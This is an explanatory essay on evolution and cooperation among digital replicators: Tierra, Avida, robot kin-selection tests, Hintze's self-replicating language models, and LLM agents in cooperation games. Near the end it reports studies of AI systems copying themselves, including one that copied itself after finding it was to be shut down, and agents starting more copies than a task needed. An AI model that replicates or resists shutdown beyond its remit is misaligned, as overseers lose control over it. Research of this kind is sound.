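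Shulman proposes ending each copy after a limited time and starting again from a saved state whose loyalty the group has tested. Hanson objects that this would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different tasks learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they learned into one mind. An emulation trained to be good on average at ten jobs may be worse at each job than a specialist. A superorganism therefore has to give up some learning to keep its members alike, and how much it should give up may differ between routine work and research.

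### Bostrom's world without fun

Hanson's ems still fall in love and have friends. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considers whether competition might eventually remove such things. He thinks nothing we know about evolution rules this out, though he doesn't predict it.

In one scenario, uploaded people begin by buying skills they used to have. One firm sells arithmetic, another sells language, and eventually a firm offers to make a customer's personal decisions. Separate modules, copied from different minds, provide these skills. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, so cooperation between them increases. People who still do everything themselves become like hobbyists who grow their own vegetables, and more efficient minds gradually outcompete them. Eventually, whole human minds may have no use, and perhaps nobody conscious will be left.

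In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers remain conscious but do only repetitive work. Love, friendship, humour and parenting survived in humans partly because they helped our ancestors to reproduce. Play, music and showing off may also have advertised health or intelligence to possible mates and allies. Uploads can reproduce without mates, and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly, so they might have much less need to impress anyone. The pessimists' point about mates is stronger here than it was against empathy. But even if the workers lost all feeling for each other, they could keep cooperating, because their work would require it.

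Bostrom and Hanson disagree partly about how easily engineers could take a mind apart. Hanson assumes that brains will remain too complex to reorganise beyond a limited set of tweaks, and expects the features that support social interaction to last longest. Even so, he thinks ems might lose some of their interest in art, sex and parenting. Bostrom points out that checking every copy for errors would not prevent his scenarios, because some of the first people to upload would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. He thinks only a single authority without outside competitors, such as a world government or a stable alliance, could tax such minds and protect the others. Shulman argues that superorganisms would make such an authority easier to create, since copies with known loyalties could staff its police, but adds that such copies could also staff a permanent tyranny.

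### How far human minds are a guide to other AIs

Shulman and Bostrom describe biological minds as a small corner of the space of possible minds, which is a good reason to be cautious about applying these scenarios to AI in general. An em's loyalty to its clan starts from human loyalty, and Hanson notes that genetic and cultural evolution have already adapted humans to life in loyal teams. An AI designed in another way might lack this starting point, and might also lack the fear of death that Shulman's emulations have to overcome.

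The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib in 2016, objects that Hanson's ems are too much like ordinary people. He suggests that employers who can choose a handful of people to copy would choose humble, uncomplaining workaholics with little personal life. In another Econlib post, he concludes that ems would differ only modestly from other AIs. If Caplan is right, Hanson's predictions about love and religion are doubtful, but his predictions about work may also apply to AIs that aren't copied from human minds.

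Events have also happened in a different order from the one Hanson assumed, since language models already do a good deal of paid work and there are still no ems. But Shulman applied his argument to intelligent programs in general in a January 2010 talk at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. The economic part applies easily to programs other than ems, because any program that can do a job from a saved state can also be run for an hour and deleted.

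It is less clear that copies of an AI would keep the same values as they learned different jobs. Hanson doubted this for emulations because a mind's values may be hard to separate from the rest of it, so adapting the mind to a task could also change its values. Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code suggests that language models have the same difficulty. Training two copies for different jobs might therefore give them different goals, even if nobody meant to change what either of them wanted.

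## Self-copying programs that evolved parasites and altruists

Very simple computer programs can copy themselves and compete for space without the human loyalties and fears that Hanson's and Shulman's emulations would have. These programs have no feelings or goals and cannot plan. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray reported what happened when he let such programs evolve.

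### Tierra

Ray's programs ran on Tierra, a simulated computer. He simulated the computer partly because programs evolving directly on real machines might turn into viruses that would be hard to get rid of. Tierra had room for about 60,000 instructions. Each program had its own block of memory and its own processor, which ran in short turns. Programs could read and run the code in each other's blocks but could not write there.

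Once memory was 80% full, a routine that Ray named the reaper began deleting programs, roughly oldest first. Programs that made errors moved up the deletion queue. Tierra also occasionally flipped a random bit, both in memory and during copying, so even a program that escaped the reaper would eventually collect enough mutations to stop working.

Ray wrote only the first program, which was 80 instructions long. It found its own beginning and end, reserved a block of the right size, copied itself there one instruction at a time, and released the copy. About 375 of these programs filled the memory. New kinds then appeared over roughly a billion executed instructions:

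| Length in instructions | What was new |
|---|---|
| 80 | Ray's original, which copies itself unaided |
| 45 | A parasite with no copying routine, which runs a neighbour's |
| 79 | Hosts on which the first parasite dies out |
| 51 | A parasite that can live on the resistant hosts |
| 80 | Hosts that take over the processors of parasites |
| 61 | Programs that can copy themselves only beside similar programs |
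| 27 | Cheats that take control as it passes between neighbours |

A single changed bit was enough to produce a parasite. Programs in Tierra find parts of their code by searching nearby memory for a short pattern that marks the place. In Ray's example, a mutation turned the pattern marking the start of the copying routine into the one marking the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced a 45-instruction offspring, which had no copying routine and couldn't reproduce alone. But if a complete program lies within a few hundred instructions, the parasite's search finds the copying routine there, and the parasite's own processor runs it.

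The host loses nothing directly, but the shorter parasite competes with it for space. When Ray switched off mutation and kept the two together, their numbers rose and fell in cycles, much like those of predators and prey. When hosts became scarce, parasites that couldn't find one made errors and soon reached the front of the reaper's queue.

The later 80-instruction hosts exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran such a host's copying routine, the routine kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its position and length with the host's, so the parasite's processor copied the host from then on. These hosts drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of very similar programs.

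The 61-instruction programs evolved in that population. To measure itself, each one jumps to a pattern at the end of its code rather than the beginning. If a similar program sits just before it in memory, the jump lands at the end of that neighbour's code, and execution continues into the start of its own. Without such a neighbour, the copying fails. Ray thinks this arrangement spread because it let programs be 24% shorter than the original. The 27-instruction cheats then occupied the memory between neighbours and intercepted the jumps.

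Ray says that close relatedness created the conditions for this cooperation. His claim would fit Hamilton's rule, but he inferred it from the order of events and did not test it by varying relatedness. The neighbour also gave up very little, since it only needed the right pattern in its tail. This was cooperation for mutual benefit rather than altruism. It was also easy to exploit, even though the cooperating programs were close relatives.

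Programs of many sizes could share the memory even when some exploited others. Ray started one community with 20 sizes of host and no mutation, and only the eight smallest sizes were left after 30 million instructions. When he added the 45-instruction parasite to the same mix, 16 sizes, including the parasite, remained after 35 million. In two other communities, the programs became about ten times longer while the mutation rate stayed the same, and both communities died out. Ray suspects that the programs had become too long to copy accurately.

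Nobody in these experiments chose which programs to keep, unlike in Boudry and Friederich's example of dog breeding. Selection still improved the programs by an engineer's standards. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes one that evolved to check whether it was finished only once every three rounds of copying, a trick that human programmers also use. But much of the evolution consisted of finding ways to exploit other programs. Ray quotes the theorist Peter Cariani's warning that devices which evolve their own standards of success would not be useful for our purposes, because those standards might differ from ours.

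### Who gets the help

In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting* (2010), Clune, Goldsby and colleagues used Avida, the system in which Misevic compared sexual and asexual programs, to study help that requires the helper to give something up. They filled a grid with 3,600 identical programs, each with eight neighbours, and added instructions for giving energy away. Each donation took 5 units from the giver and gave the recipient 50. Programs with more energy ran faster and could reproduce sooner. Each program could make up to 100 donations, and the researchers ran every experiment 50 times.

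When programs could give to their parents and offspring, they evolved to make nearly 100 donations each. Giving to a random neighbour did badly, even though neighbours were often related because offspring landed close to their parents. A likely reason is that neighbours also compete for the same squares, and such local competition is a problem for Hamilton's rule.

The researchers then added an instruction for giving to any neighbour whose code was at least 85% the same. Programs evolved to use it about 90 times each and to give to kin fewer than 10 times. These programs reproduced sexually, so an offspring might not inherit the instruction for helping. About 35% of donations to kin had gone to programs that would have failed the similarity test. In MSUToday's *New MSU research sheds light on how we become altruistic*, Robert Pennock, one of the researchers, says that populations given the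 choice will stop helping kin and help similar organisms instead.

A still more accurate rule would be to help only those who also help. Biologists call a gene for this a "green beard", after an imagined gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. Clune and colleagues added an instruction that gave energy only to neighbours that had used the same instruction at least once. They expected it to win, but helping based on similarity did better.

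A program that donated once got the same label as one that donated 100 times. Others were equally willing to help both, but the first gave up only 5 units and the second gave up 500. Selection therefore didn't raise the amount of help. The green beard won when programs had to donate 100 times to qualify, or when different beard colours showed how much each program gave.

Identical weights could mislead copies of an AI in the same way, since they don't show what instructions another copy has received.

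### Robots and Hamilton's rule

The Avida programs could direct their help at particular neighbours. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested what group membership alone would do, using simulated robots that couldn't recognise each other or remember past encounters. The small wheeled robots pushed food items towards a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could take a reward for itself or have one shared among the other seven robots in its group. A neural network with 33 inherited weights controlled both its movements and this choice.

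Each population had 200 groups of eight robots and evolved for 500 generations. The researchers set the relatedness in each group by cloning. Eight clones have a relatedness of 1. With seven clones and one outsider, each clone finds six copies of itself among its seven companions and the outsider finds none, so the group average is

$$r = \frac{7 \times \tfrac{6}{7} + 1 \times 0}{8} = 0.75$$

They tried five levels of relatedness and five ratios of cost to benefit, with 20 populations for each of the 25 combinations. Hamilton's rule predicts that sharing will spread when $r$ is greater than $c/b$. If an item is worth four times as much to the others as to the robot that found it, $c/b$ is 0.25. Sharing should then spread in groups with a relatedness of 0.5 or more and die out among unrelated robots. At a relatedness of exactly 0.25, selection should favour neither choice.

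The results matched the rule in all 25 combinations. When relatedness equalled $c/b$, the robots shared about half of the items on average, as they had at the start, and populations varied much more than in the other cases. The rule held even though single mutations often had large effects or changed several behaviours at once, which biologists had thought might make it fail. The test was also simpler than nature because the value of sharing an item never depended on what the other robots did.

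Biologists still disagree about the theory behind the rule. Some researchers want to replace it because they think it can't explain extreme altruism in social insects. In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) argue that these objections come from misunderstanding the theory.

A similar experiment gave robots a choice between small tokens that one robot could push and large ones that needed several. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reports that unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related robots worked together on the large ones, at some disadvantage to themselves.

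Unrelated partners might still help each other if each returned the other's favours. In the simulations reported in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, small random changes to selfish robots never produced this behaviour. But when the researchers added about one reciprocating robot per generation, reciprocity lasted in all 15 runs and led to fairly high levels of helping.

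### When a shorter life wins

In Avida and the robot experiments, the researchers set how long individuals could live. Most biologists think selection cannot favour a shorter life unless the individual gets some benefit in return, such as more offspring early on. If a population carried genes for dying early, a mutant without them could live longer and use the space others had given up.

Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam (2015), in *Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection*, found that this reasoning can fail when individuals live and reproduce locally. Their model works like a field of grass with grazing animals. Each square on a grid is bare, has grass, or has grass and a grazer. Grass spreads to bare squares next to it, and grazers breed into neighbouring squares that have grass. A grazer that uses up its grass dies and leaves bare ground. A grazer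 can also die from an inherited chance of death, $q$, in each time step, which leaves the grass behind. Its average built-in lifespan is

$$L = \frac{1}{q}$$

so a $q$ of 0.1 gives an average of 10 steps. If $q$ is zero, the grazer lives until its food runs out. Offspring inherit $q$ and the rate of breeding, with occasional mutations.

Longer-lived mutants did better at first, sometimes for hundreds of generations. But they used up more of the grass around them, leaving their descendants with bare ground. Shorter-lived lineages left grass for their descendants, who eventually spread into the areas the longer-lived ones had stripped. The lifespan that evolved depended on how quickly grass grew and grazers ate it. It was about three steps in one setting and 170 in another.

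To test this advantage, the researchers put a single newcomer into an established population and followed its descendants. In one setting, a newcomer whose descendants could evolve a limited lifespan took over an immortal population in 2.4% of trials, compared with about 0.01% for an immortal newcomer. Immortal newcomers never took over a population with limited lifespans in several million trials. Where grass grew slowest, immortal populations died out even on a grid of 2,000 by 2,000 squares, while populations with limited lifespans could usually survive on a grid of 250 by 250.

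The effect disappeared when offspring could travel far compared with the size of the grid, because a long-lived lineage then damaged the ground for everyone instead of leaving its own descendants with the worst of it. It also disappeared when food was so plentiful that grazers could eat and breed as much as the model allowed. When the researchers added deaths from an outside cause, such as predators, grazers evolved a lower built-in chance of death, so their total chance of death stayed about the same.

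Selection therefore doesn't always favour whatever lasts longest. But the model gives little reason to expect AI systems to evolve shorter lives. An operator can send a copy to a data centre on another continent, so the copy doesn't have to rely on resources its parent has used up. Operators also replace old systems regularly, which has the same effect as predators in the model. An AI system that kept spreading within one isolated network, with a fixed supply of computing power, would be more like the grazers.

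### Replicators that nobody wrote

Tierra and Avida each began with a hand-written self-copying program. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts such programs with ones that arise without a designer, and mentions earlier work that found self-copying programs by random search. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) studied how self-copying programs can arise when programs modify each other.

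The simulation began with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. Ten of the 256 possible byte values were commands, such as moving to another position or copying one byte. There was no command for reproducing, and nobody scored the results. In each round, or epoch, the simulation joined random pairs of strings end to end, ran the combined code for a limited time, and split it in two again. While the code ran, either half could change itself or its partner.

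A string that reliably copies itself over its partner turns one copy into two, so its numbers can grow very quickly. The researchers couldn't easily search for such strings directly, because a replicator may occupy only part of a string. They looked instead for a sudden change in the whole population, when copies of a few bytes came to dominate it. They did 1,000 runs of each kind:

| Start | Epochs | Runs in which replicators took over |
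|---|---|---|
| Random strings, with mutation | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random strings, no mutation, fixed pattern of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
| Random strings, with mutation | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random strings plus one written replicator | 128 | 22% |

If replicators had usually been present by luck at the start, far more of the short runs should have had a takeover, since a single hand-written replicator took over in 22% of runs of that length. Mutation wasn't necessary either. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues conclude that most replicators arose because programs rewrote themselves and each other. *BFF* (2026), a follow-up paper, thanks Vassilis Papadopoulos for pointing out that randomness finds self-replicators quickly, so chance may matter more than the first paper suggested.

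The researchers also put 32,400 programs on a grid where each could interact only with those nearby. Replicators spread more slowly there, and different versions had time to compete for space. In a similar experiment with another programming language, several slightly different replicators were still present after 20,000 steps.

Replicators didn't arise in every language. In one language with a single, more complicated instruction, the shortest replicator the researchers could write took 60 bytes. They designed a variant that needed only 25, but random strings still produced no replicators in billions of executions, although hand-written ones often took over in both languages. A language model's weights take up billions of bytes, so we shouldn't expect a model to start copying itself through random changes. If it did copy itself, it would more likely use ordinary file-copying commands.

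### What changes when the replicators can plan

Like the chain letters, the programs in these experiments spread without any desire to. A program in Tierra had no plan for avoiding the reaper, so its success doesn't show whether an AI would resist shutdown in order to finish a task, as Omohundro's chess robot would.

Planning could make cooperation easier. The robots never found reciprocity by chance, but a mind that understood the game could propose it in the first round. The grazers avoided stripping their surroundings only because lineages that stripped theirs died out. A mind that could predict the shortage might ration its food and have no need to die early. It could also agree on rations with its neighbours, though each would have to trust the others to keep to them.

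Planning would help cheats as well. The first parasite in Tierra depended on a lucky change to one bit, but an AI could look for a way to use another system's processor. Its victim could also look for a defence without waiting for a mutation. It is hard to say which side would gain more. Parasites had an easy target in Tierra because Ray let every program run its neighbours' code, which an operator of AI systems could forbid.

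Ray, Clune and Waibel also fixed who could meet whom. Programs in Tierra depended on what happened to be nearby in memory, those in Avida had eight neighbours, and the robots stayed in the groups the researchers had formed. A mind that could choose its partners might leave a cheat and look for someone better, but AI instances often can't choose either, because their operator decides which ones work together. Whether Waibel's robots evolved to share depended partly on how many clones the researchers put in each group. An operator that kept the most successful teams of AI systems and discarded the rest could similarly influence whether the systems cooperate, even if it had grouped them only for convenience.

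## Language models that reproduce, and why perfect copies do not evolve

The programs in Tierra and Avida could evolve because copying sometimes introduced errors. A language model can be copied without errors, because a computer can check that every bit of the new weight file matches the original. Hintze (2026) concludes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model that reproduces by copying its weight file does not evolve. It could become very common, but the millionth copy would be identical to the first, so selection would have no differences to act on.

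Hintze, who works at Dalarna University in Sweden, asked whether a language model could reproduce in a way that leaves room for evolution. He compares five modes:

| How the model reproduces | What the offspring inherits | Where variation comes from | Cost of one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its weight file | The weights, exactly | Nowhere | Copying a file |
| Writes out a program that trains a new model | The text of the program | Errors in writing it out | Training a small model |
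| Copies its weights and alters some of them | The weights | Random changes during copying | Copying a file |
| Teaches a new model with text it generates | The program and part of the knowledge | Errors in writing out the program | Billions of tokens and days of computing |
| Copies its weights and trains the copy further | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the texts | One round of further training |

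Other researchers had already shown that models can copy their weight files. Hintze tested the next three modes and left the last for future work.

### A program that trains its own successor

A language model normally can't read its own weights, so Hintze borrowed a scheme from the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann worked out that a self-reproducing machine needs a description of itself, which it must use both as instructions for building its offspring and as something to copy into the offspring.

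In Hintze's version, the description is a short computer program, which he calls the genome. When the model receives the prompt "Let there be life!", it writes out its genome. A closed-off environment runs that program, which trains a new model to write out the same text. The environment then prompts the new model. A language model picks each character partly at random, using probabilities it has learned, so it occasionally writes a wrong one, and these errors are the mutations.

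Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome under Hintze's direction. It was 1,791 characters long and built a model with about 1.2 million weights. He followed it for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each. Between 14 and 15 of the 20 were exact copies, and none of the others could reproduce, because a typing error nearly always breaks a program. He then added comments, which a computer copies but does not run. One model changed "ever" to "evs." in a comment, and all 20 of its offspring had the same change, so offspring do inherit mutations that don't break the program.

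### What selection improved and what it neglected

Hintze built an organism that copied itself poorly, so that selection had something to improve. Its genome contained 48 short lines, or genes, which together determined settings such as the size of the new model and how fast it learned. A mutation in a gene changed a setting slightly instead of breaking the program. Only about 5.5% of the organism's offspring were exact copies.

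He started a population of 100 such organisms and gave each the same computing budget, $B$, in every generation. An organism spent $C$ of this on its own training and could use the rest to make offspring, at a fixed cost $R$ each:

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{B-C}{R} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean that $k$, the number of offspring, is rounded down. The first organism had a budget of 40 and used 15.6 on training and 1 on each offspring, so it had 24 offspring. The environment then drew 100 of all the offspring at random for the next generation. There was no other scoring, so an organism could do better only by using less of its budget on training or by having more offspring that worked.

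Over 16 generations, average copy fidelity rose from 5.5% to 92%. The population nearly died out early, with only 7 to 12 working organisms in each of the first three generations after the start. Two mutations account for the improvement. Each deleted a line break and so disabled two genes. The first mutation made the model slightly larger, and its carrier produced 12 exact copies out of 21. The second made the model learn faster, which raised the number of exact copies to 21 out of 25. All 88 working organisms in the last generation descended from the first organism through both mutations.

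In an earlier experiment, Hintze had selected parents only for how fast they trained. One mutant lost its genes and barely trained its model, so it finished very quickly. It took 99 of the 100 places for parents in generation 17, but none of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

Hintze then followed three single lineages to see what happens to parts of a genome that are not under selection. One carried an abridged short story by Ambrose Bierce. Selection favored accurate copying that used few resources, and the resources needed for a copy fell more than 20,000-fold. The story lost its title, and two deletions cut it from 2,141 characters to 1,282. The second lineage began with 100 facts that its model could recall when asked. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines containing them had mutated, and the model answered 84 questions correctly. The third carried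 instructions for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Selection favored high scores, and the lineage played perfectly after 107 steps. But selection did not favor efficient copying in that lineage, and an early mutation doubled the resources needed for a copy.

Cooperation could be lost in the same way. Hendrycks argues that competition selects against scruples because they cost money. Hintze's results suggest that a lineage that copies itself with errors could also lose a cooperative habit that costs nothing, because nobody selects for it. This is only an analogy, though. The story occupied its own lines, so errors there didn't affect anything else. In a large model, the habit of considering other people may depend on the same weights as useful skills, so selection for those skills might preserve it.

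### Populations that stopped mutating

Hintze next let the program copy the model's weights and change a few of them at random, which takes much less computation than training a new model every time. Each model had 10,761 weights and wrote both the copying program and instructions for the block game. He ran 100 populations of 100 organisms each at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations.

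The first organism handled 50% of the blocks correctly, and the working organisms ended at an average of 57% to 60%, still far from perfect play. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful mutations built up faster than selection could remove them. Twelve populations at that rate survived by ceasing to mutate. Nearly all their working organisms had the same two new characters in the line that altered the weights, a change that arose independently in each population. The characters turned the rest of the line into a comment, so the program still copied the weights but no longer changed them. When Hintze ran 80 more populations in which exact copies could not become parents, all of them died out.

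An exact copier has an immediate advantage, because none of its offspring are broken. Suppose two types each make two copies in every round, but one in ten copies of the first type contains a fatal error. The first type then grows by a factor of 1.8 per round and the second by a factor of 2. If they start in equal numbers, after 20 rounds the second outnumbers the first by

$$\left(\frac{2}{1.8}\right)^{20} \approx 8.2$$

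The first type's errors might eventually have produced something better, but the exact copier can take over before that happens. Hintze cites biological research in which selection lowered mutation rates even where higher rates would have helped in the long run. In living things, chance and the resources needed for accurate copying keep the rate from reaching zero. Software needs almost no resources to copy itself without errors.

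An AI that could plan would have another reason to copy itself exactly. Omohundro and Bostrom expect advanced agents to protect their goals from change, and a mutation might change those goals. Hintze ends his discussion by asking any AI that reads the paper not to make itself evolve. One of his reasons is that after enough generations its descendants would no longer be the same AI.

If a digital replicator sets its mutation rate to zero, its copies keep the character it had at that moment. A population of exact copies that cooperate with each other would be safe from one threat seen in Tierra, where a single changed bit turned a program into a parasite. But if the original treated outsiders badly, so would every copy, and selection within the population couldn't improve them. How such AIs behaved would depend mainly on how developers had trained the original.

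A replicator that copies itself exactly could expand without evolving, filling every machine it reached as long as conditions suited it. But its copies would share every weakness, so a defence that stopped one would stop the others too, unless one of them worked out a way round it and could pass that on.

### A real model that taught its child

Hintze's evolving models had little knowledge beyond their own genomes. He used Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest language models with general knowledge, to test whether a more capable model could reproduce by training a successor. Qwen3-0.6B has about 600 million weights and learned from roughly 36 trillion tokens of text, more than any genome could contain. The child therefore started with random weights and learned from text that its parent generated.

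After training on 2 billion tokens, the child could copy the genome well enough that most of its own offspring's genomes worked. But on seven standard tests, it had gained only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. The training took about two days on a professional graphics processor, which costs $100 to $200 to rent for that long, or three days on a consumer card. Hintze estimates that training a population of 100 children, each on five times as much text, would take a consumer card about four and a half years. It is unclear whether more text would close the child's gap with its parent, because the best-fitting curve levels off at 41% of the parent's advantage, but a straight line fits the data about as well.

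Qwen3-0.6B also couldn't have written its own genome, so Hintze had to train it to recite one. Seven of the models he tried wrote genomes that worked for at least two generations, but the smallest had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. At present, the models that can evolve by retraining are tiny, and capable models can copy themselves without large resources only by making perfect copies, which do not evolve. Hintze still thinks the tiny models are worth watching, because someone could cheaply breed them for a narrow purpose such as exploiting a security flaw.

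### Where variation comes back in

Two instances with the same weights can behave differently by chance, since each generates its text partly at random. These differences can lead to evolution only if later instances inherit them.

One way is fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. A company could copy a model, train the copies on different texts, and keep the one that earned the most. In the mode Hintze left untested, the offspring would also inherit the training texts and could change them before training the next generation. He calls this "Lamarckian self-modification", after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. The insecure-code experiment suggests that fine-tuning for a job could also change how a copy treats its partners.

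Saved memories and prompts can vary without any change to the weights. Suppose two copies of an agent negotiate with suppliers and keep notes on what worked. One notes that suppliers rarely check the small print, and the other notes that honest dealing brings repeat business. If an operator starts a hundred new agents with the notes of whichever copy earned more that month, the new agents inherit that copy's way of treating suppliers. Prompts can evolve in the same way, as they did in the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues.

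Competition between different models can continue even if every model copies itself exactly. If one company's model gains users and another's loses them, the average behaviour of AI systems changes even though neither model has changed. This competition would end once only one model was left, but developers keep releasing new ones.

Inheriting what earlier generations learned can make a population change much faster. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare populations whose members choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds in each generation. The first action succeeds with probability $p$, and those who choose wrongly leave no offspring. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if a share $p$ of its members choose the first action, because a lineage that always makes the same choice dies out the first time it fails. If the share is $f$ instead, the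 lineage loses this much growth per generation, measured in natural logarithms:

$$\mathcal{R}_p(f) = p\ln\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0.5 in nearly all the population. The loss is then 0.193, so a lineage with the best share outgrows the rest by about 21% per generation. If it starts as one individual in a million, it needs about 72 generations to make up half the population. If no such lineage exists and every individual copies itself exactly, the population never adapts. But if each generation learned enough to close half the remaining gap and passed on what it had learned, $f$ would be within one percentage point of the best share after five generations.

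Lo and Zhao add a further mechanism, in which agents generate several versions of themselves, test them and keep the best. They prove that this is the fastest of the three as long as learning is effective enough. But the agents improve only by the standard they use in testing, so if that standard is wrong, testing more versions leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner, even as their scores rise. An agent that judged new versions of itself only by how much work they finished could quickly become a worse partner, but also measuring how its partners fared could quickly make it a better one. In their model, natural selection on actual results can correct a wrong standard, but this may take a long time.

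The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". A rule that covered only weight files would not give humans that control, because agents could still pass on notes and prompts.

### Being able to copy oneself and being inclined to

Several tests have measured whether AI systems can copy a model to another machine when told to. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 11 of 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks 11 tasks from RepliBench, which tests the skills that self-replication requires. The best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025, but models did worse on the later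 stages and were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reports success in 81% of runs for Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for GPT-5.4, excluding runs in which the model refused. Both were copying a Qwen model's weights rather than their own, and the target machines had no real defences. One small Qwen model copied its own weights in 33% of runs.

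These results show how able models are to replicate, but not whether they would do so unprompted. As of 2025, the AI Security Institute had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Pan and colleagues describe cases of a system copying itself without explicit instructions, but they had placed it in a situation where it could discover that people meant to shut it down.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tried to measure how inclined models are to replicate. They gave 21 models the job of running an online service and never told them to replicate. More than half showed a marked tendency to start more copies of the service than the job required. In one task, where the service was overloaded, Qwen 2.5 72B made too many copies in all ten trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in none. In another, where an outside process kept closing copies of the service,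 Claude Sonnet 4 made too many in 90% of trials and Qwen 2.5 72B in none.

The second task explicitly told the agents to keep the service running, so making extra copies could have been a cautious way to do the job. An engineer might likewise rent too many servers before a busy weekend without wanting more servers for their own sake. The two models' ranking also reversed between tasks, so neither result looks like evidence of a stable desire for more copies.

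## Language-model agents in games of cooperation under selection

When an operator starts several agents, they may deal with one another many times, which can make cooperation advantageous. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Fourteen entries, plus a program that chose at random, played matches of 200 rounds. The winner was tit for tat, the simplest entry, which cooperates in the first round and then does whatever its partner did in the previous round. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries. Tit for tat won again, although the entrants knew it had won the first.

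Tit for tat can never score more than its partner in a match. It won because it earned about 3 points a round with every program that would cooperate, while programs that tried to exploit one another often ended up earning 1.

Cooperation in a repeated game depends on the future. Suppose a partner cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects for good. After each round, there is a probability $\delta$ of another. With the usual payoffs, a player who always cooperates gets 3 in every round, while a player who defects gets 5 once and 1 from then on. Cooperating is at least as good if

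$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{which means} \quad \delta \ge \frac{1}{2}$$

If $\delta$ is 0.8, cooperating earns 15 points on average and defecting earns 9. If $\delta$ is 0.25, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns about 5.3.

An unlimited lifespan can therefore help cooperation. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Neither then has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Minds that need not die have no known last round, so $\delta$, the chance of playing the same partner again, can be close to 1. But a long life doesn't guarantee a high $\delta$. An instance that its operator deletes in the evening has little time to play anyone again, however long the model's weights are kept.

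Copying makes retaliation harder because the victim may not recognise the cheat. An agent could take its 5 points, shut down, and come back as a fresh copy under another name. The victim might respond by holding every copy of that model responsible. This would give the model's operator a good reason to keep all its copies honest, but it would also punish copies that had different instructions and had done nothing wrong.

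### Reputation in a donor game

Agents that never meet twice can still cooperate if each can find out how the other treated earlier partners. Suppose helping costs the donor $c$ and is worth $b$ to the recipient, and the donor knows the recipient's record with probability $q$. A policy of helping only those with a good record can hold out against agents that never help if

$$qb > c$$

If recipients gain twice what donors give up, a policy of helping based on the recipient's record is stable only if the probability $q$ that a donor knows that record is above one half. Agents that can shed a bad record by restarting as new copies lower $q$ and make the policy less stable for everyone.

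In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language models play a game of this kind. Twelve agents each started with 10 units and wrote down a strategy. For 12 rounds they met in random pairs, and one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, who received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, but the donor saw how the recipient had behaved recently. The six richest agents then went on to the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

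All the agents in a society ran on the same model, and results differed greatly between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet societies learned to cooperate and earned the most. Gemini 1.5 Flash societies earned less and showed little sign of learning, and GPT-4o agents became more distrustful over the generations. When the researchers let agents spend resources to punish others, Claude societies earned even more, but societies of the other two models did not benefit. Results also varied between societies running the same model, depending on the strategies they happened to start with.

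Being copies with the same weights was therefore not enough to make the agents cooperate. Each agent was told to end up with as many units as possible and was told that only the better half would survive. This goal concerned only the agent's own total, so the copies were rivals for the six places among the survivors.

Claude's strategies became better at handling a problem that simple reputations don't solve. When everyone behaves well, an agent that gives to everyone does just as well as one that refuses cheats, so indiscriminate givers can become common. Cheats then do well again. An agent that refuses a cheat may also look like a cheat to anyone who sees only the refusal. Some later Claude strategies had donors consider how a recipient's own partners had treated others, which lets a donor tell a justified refusal from a selfish one.

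### Strategies written in advance

A model that has to choose a move in every round may lose track of the game, so its play is a poor measure of its strategy. In 2025, Richard Willis and others instead asked models to write complete strategies, turned these into programs, and had the programs compete much as those in Axelrod's tournaments did. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the study with four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and then, in *Not a Monolith* (2026), with models from four Chinese laboratories.

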